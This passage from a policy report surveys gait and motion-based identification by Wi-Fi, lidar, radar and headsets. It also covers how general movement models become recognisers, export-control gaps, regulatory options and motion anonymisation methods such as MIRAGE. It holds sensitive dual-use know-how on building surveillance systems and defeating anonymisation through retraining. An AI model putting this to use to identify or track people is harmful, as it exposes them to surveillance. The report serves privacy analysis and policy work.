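The method mostly failed when the antenna position changed. For most pairs of positions, a network trained at one and tested at the other was right less than 5% of the time, and even the most similar pair gave little more than 25%. Participants took part for no more than an hour and were told not to wear baggy clothes, skirts or heels. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the method could recognise someone a month later in a long coat.

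Todt and colleagues describe how a repressive state might use the method at a café. When people walk past with their phones, each phone's hardware address labels the recording. If they leave their phones at home on the day of a protest, the café's Wi-Fi could still recognise them. On this evidence, the method could plausibly recognise a modest number of regular passers-by at one café, but not follow strangers across a city.

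### Lidar and radar

Wang and colleagues recorded the 725 walkers in MMGait with five sensors at once, including a lidar scanner, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a type of radar that can work through fog and rain. They trained the networks on 200 people and then tested them on matching the other 525. This test is closer to a police search than the headset and Wi-Fi tests, in which the software was trained on the same people it had to identify.

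Lidar was almost as accurate as ordinary video for normal walks. Radar was much worse because it records far fewer points on the body. Wang and colleagues also matched lidar scans against a gallery of video recordings. The right person ranked first in 75.8% of cases, or 35.3% after a change of clothes. A police force could therefore use a lidar scan, which contains no picture, to search its video recordings for a person.

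| Test | People to choose from | Trained on the same people? | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset, 100 seconds | 55,541 | Yes | 94.3 |
| Headset, 10 seconds | 55,541 | Yes | 73.2 |
| Wi-Fi, same antenna position | 161 | Yes | 99.5 |
| Wi-Fi, different antenna position | 161 | Yes | Mostly below 5 |
| Lidar, normal walk | 525 | No | 97.0 |
| Lidar compared with video, normal walk | 525 | No | 75.8 |
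| Radar, normal walk | 525 | No | 39.5 |
| Radar, changed clothes | 525 | No | 28.3 |

All of these tests were closed-set, and Todt and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show how well the method handles people outside the training data.

Results are also hard to compare because the number of people tested varies so much between studies. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers on privacy and headset motion in *SoK*. Among the 50 papers on ways to protect users, the number of people tested ranged from 4 to 56,082, with a median of 61.

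### How a general model becomes part of a recogniser

By changing only the labels in the training data, a developer can often turn a model of movement into one that identifies people. Ibragimov and colleagues note that the recordings and learning algorithm can stay the same when the target changes from a person's identity to, for example, their gender.

In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) trained ten network designs made for recognising actions from skeleton data to identify 40 people instead. The networks named the right person in 48% to 77% of clips, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The better of two designs made for gait scored 76%, so the best action designs identified people just as well.

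The same measurements can also serve several tasks. Dao and colleagues found that estimates of joint forces slightly improved gait recognition. They also gave those estimates to an action-recognition network and to Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model. Action recognition improved by 2 percentage points on one dataset, and by about 7 points for strenuous actions such as punching. Qwen's descriptions of fitness exercises also came closer to the reference descriptions. The gains were modest, but they show that a method for describing exercise can also help identify people, including those wearing coats.

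Gait recognition also uses other general models, including pose estimators for skeletons, 3D body models for a person's build and, in BigGait, an unmodified general image model. *Privacy Beyond Pixels* warns that the features general video models extract can reveal skin colour, gender and clothing. An organisation that deletes its videos but keeps these features may still hold sensitive information about the people filmed.

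To turn a pose estimator into a surveillance system, a developer still needs labelled recordings to train the matching step, a gallery to search and access to cameras. Labelled recordings are the easiest to obtain, because public datasets exist and the training recordings do not have to show the people the police are looking for. Wang and colleagues have also published trained networks, although such networks often lose accuracy on unfamiliar cameras. General models may reduce the need for labelled recordings, as Qwen3.6-27B did in the office test by Dominguez-Dager and colleagues. A gallery with recordings of named people walking is harder to get. Police and large shops already have cameras, which gives them a big advantage over most other users.

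### From research papers to surveillance patents

*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) analysed more than 19,000 research papers and 23,000 patents. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that most of this work focused on detecting humans, although computer vision also has uses in robotics, protein design and climate modelling. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia (2025). The papers also tended to describe people as "objects", which makes possible surveillance uses harder to see.

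An earlier version of the study, Kalluri (2023), traced computer-vision research to more than 11,000 surveillance patents. At 74% of the institutions whose papers had contributed to patents of any kind, most of those papers had contributed to surveillance patents.

This is good evidence that research often leads to surveillance technology, but weaker evidence about what police have, because many patents never become products. "Data about people" is also broad, and could include a car detecting a pedestrian. The figures cover all of computer vision, so they do not show how much gait research is used in surveillance.

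### Why export rules mostly miss published code

American export rules generally do not apply to software and technical information that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Posting code on a public website is enough to put it outside the rules, except for some encryption software. Trained weights can also fall outside them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security first wrote a control on the weights of very large AI models, in January 2025, it excluded published weights. That May, it announced that it would withdraw the whole rule.

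The EU's control list has a similar exemption for software in the public domain. That exemption does not cover Article 5, the rule on unlisted surveillance products. But whether Article 5 applies depends on what the exporter or a national authority knows about the intended use, and a developer usually knows nothing about how an anonymous downloader intends to use the software.

A new entry on an export control list or a control on certain buyers would do little about networks like those from MMGait, which anyone can download. To stop them spreading, a government would have to restrict publication. That would also prevent other researchers from checking the results, and in the United States it would invite a free-speech challenge. Export rules can still apply to what a company adds privately, such as an unpublished version that it adapts for a particular police force.

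The exemption is awkward because export law still applies to a company that sells gait software only to customers it has checked, but may not apply to one that gives the same software to everybody.

### Where controls could apply

Restricting general models would stop little surveillance and do a lot of damage to other work. Clinics use motion tracking to follow patients' recovery, and engineers use it to train robots. Police could keep using the copies of these models already online. Restricting only networks trained specifically to identify people would do less damage. The ten civil society groups that asked BIS to control remote biometric identification argued for something close to this. As a technical alternative, *Privacy Beyond Pixels* proposes removing personal information from a video model's features. This would help a hospital that wants to share data safely, but an operator who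 wants to identify people would leave the information in.

KIT's *BFId dataset agreement* already limits use of the Wi-Fi recordings to academic research and forbids users to pass them on. On its *BFId Dataset* page, KIT also asks applicants who are students or on temporary contracts for the details of a permanent member of staff. Ibragimov and colleagues recommend controlled access when researchers cannot safely publish their recordings. Such agreements can keep volunteers' data away from commercial surveillance developers, but they also exclude a company that wants to build a Wi-Fi fall alarm for older people. They do not stop a police force from recording suspects itself.

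A limit on galleries is better targeted, because a physiotherapist or a robot rarely needs to search the records of thousands of named strangers. The strict-necessity test in European law and the *Bridges* ruling on watchlists already partly regulate galleries. The main burden would fall on products that recognise their own users. For example, a shared headset could load each family member's settings, and Nair and colleagues suggest that motion data could help catch cheats. The law could exempt small galleries of people who have chosen to enrol. It would also have to cover galleries without names, since the café in the Wi-Fi example could collect recordings first and attach identities later.

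The sensor is the best place to stop an eavesdropper. KIT (2025) reports that Todt and colleagues want privacy safeguards in 802.11bf, a Wi-Fi standard for sensing. Encrypting the beamforming reports would keep out anyone without access to the network, but it would require a change to the standard and could make some devices incompatible. Sending the reports less often is not enough, because identification accuracy barely fell when the researchers tried it. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes altering the reports to give a mathematical privacy guarantee while preserving the connection's performance.

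It is harder to limit what cameras and lidar capture, since a driverless car has to detect pedestrians. Manufacturers need to keep some recordings for training and crash investigations, but they do not need to keep recordings of every pedestrian for months. Rules on storing and sharing recordings would therefore interfere less with safety than rules on the sensors.

Rules based on purpose interfere least with other work. They let clinics measure a patient's stride and cars avoid pedestrians, and restrict only the use of the same data to find or identify someone. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to live police searches, and the charity JUSTICE wants British law to define policing tools by what they do. Such rules are hard to enforce because a device that listens to Wi-Fi reports gives no sign of its presence, and a search of old footage is just as hard to notice. A government that tracks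 dissidents is also unlikely to enforce such a rule against itself.

Rules on permitted purposes and galleries, backed by records of every search, would probably prevent the most misuse by police who answer to independent courts, with the least harm to medicine and robotics. Safeguards in the sensor are more useful against criminals or a foreign state because they work even if the observer breaks the law.

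### Motion anonymisation

Motion anonymisation changes a recording so that it still shows what someone is doing but not who they are. It could let a clinic or a games company share data with less risk.

*Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) describes an anonymiser for headsets that combines the player's movements with random noise. During training, one network measures whether the action still looks the same, and another measures whether the movements still look like the same player's. The anonymiser adjusts its output to preserve the action and disguise the player.

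Another approach is motion retargeting. *Privacy-centric Deep Motion Retargeting for Anonymization of Skeleton-Based Motion Visualization* (Carr, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to skeleton data. The software transfers a person's movements to a skeleton with different limb lengths.

*Pantomime* (Hanisch, Todt and Strufe, 2026) uses general models of human movement to make people harder to identify. The system converts each pose into a short code, adds random noise to the code and converts it back into a pose. The result should still look natural because the models have learned which poses are plausible. More noise hides more of the person's identity but also changes the movement more. The paper reports that the system reduced identification accuracy to 10%.

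How easily people can be identified after their recordings are anonymised depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who is unaware of the anonymisation uses a network trained on ordinary recordings. One who has access to the anonymiser can run labelled recordings through it and train a new network on the results. The *MIRAGE* paper compares both kinds of attack on the same 40 people and measures how well software recognises their actions, with and without retraining.

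| Recordings | People identified, existing network (%) | People identified, retrained network (%) | Actions recognised, existing network (%) | Actions recognised, retrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.4 | 75.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Each frame altered separately | 44.3 | 69.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| MIRAGE, which also uses earlier frames | 10.4 | 43.4 | 37.0 | 83.9 |
| Best retargeting method | 22.1 | 12.2 | 75.8 | 55.4 |

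MIRAGE appears to work very well until the attacker retrains. The strongest attack on it identified the right person in 49.3% of clips, and Carr and colleagues say their system reduces identity leakage but does not anonymise. Identification rates also vary widely between people. In one test with an existing network, people were identifiable in 8.7% of clips on average, but the most exposed person was identifiable in 41.2% of theirs.

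Carr and colleagues emphasise the results from retrained networks, which make retargeting look private but not very useful. But attackers and legitimate users can both choose whichever network works better for them. When they do, retargeting leaves 22.1% of clips identifiable and 75.8% of actions recognisable, compared with 43.4% and 83.9% for MIRAGE. Retargeting therefore seems the better choice when privacy matters most, although this retargeting method cannot run live because it needs the complete clip and a substitute skeleton.

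Both methods also move the joints by about 21 centimetres on average. Software may still detect that someone is walking, but a physiotherapist could hardly use the result to measure their stride.

Many published claims of protection may be too optimistic. Ibragimov and colleagues found that 26 of the 50 papers on protecting headset users tested the protection only against attackers who did not know about it. Only five tested it against attackers who knew about it as well as those who did not.

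Anonymisation also depends on whoever holds the original recording. It can protect a patient when a clinic sends data to a contractor, but not a passer-by if the camera's operator wants to identify them. Only three of the 50 papers cover protection that works before a sensor records anything, such as footwear that changes the wearer's walk.
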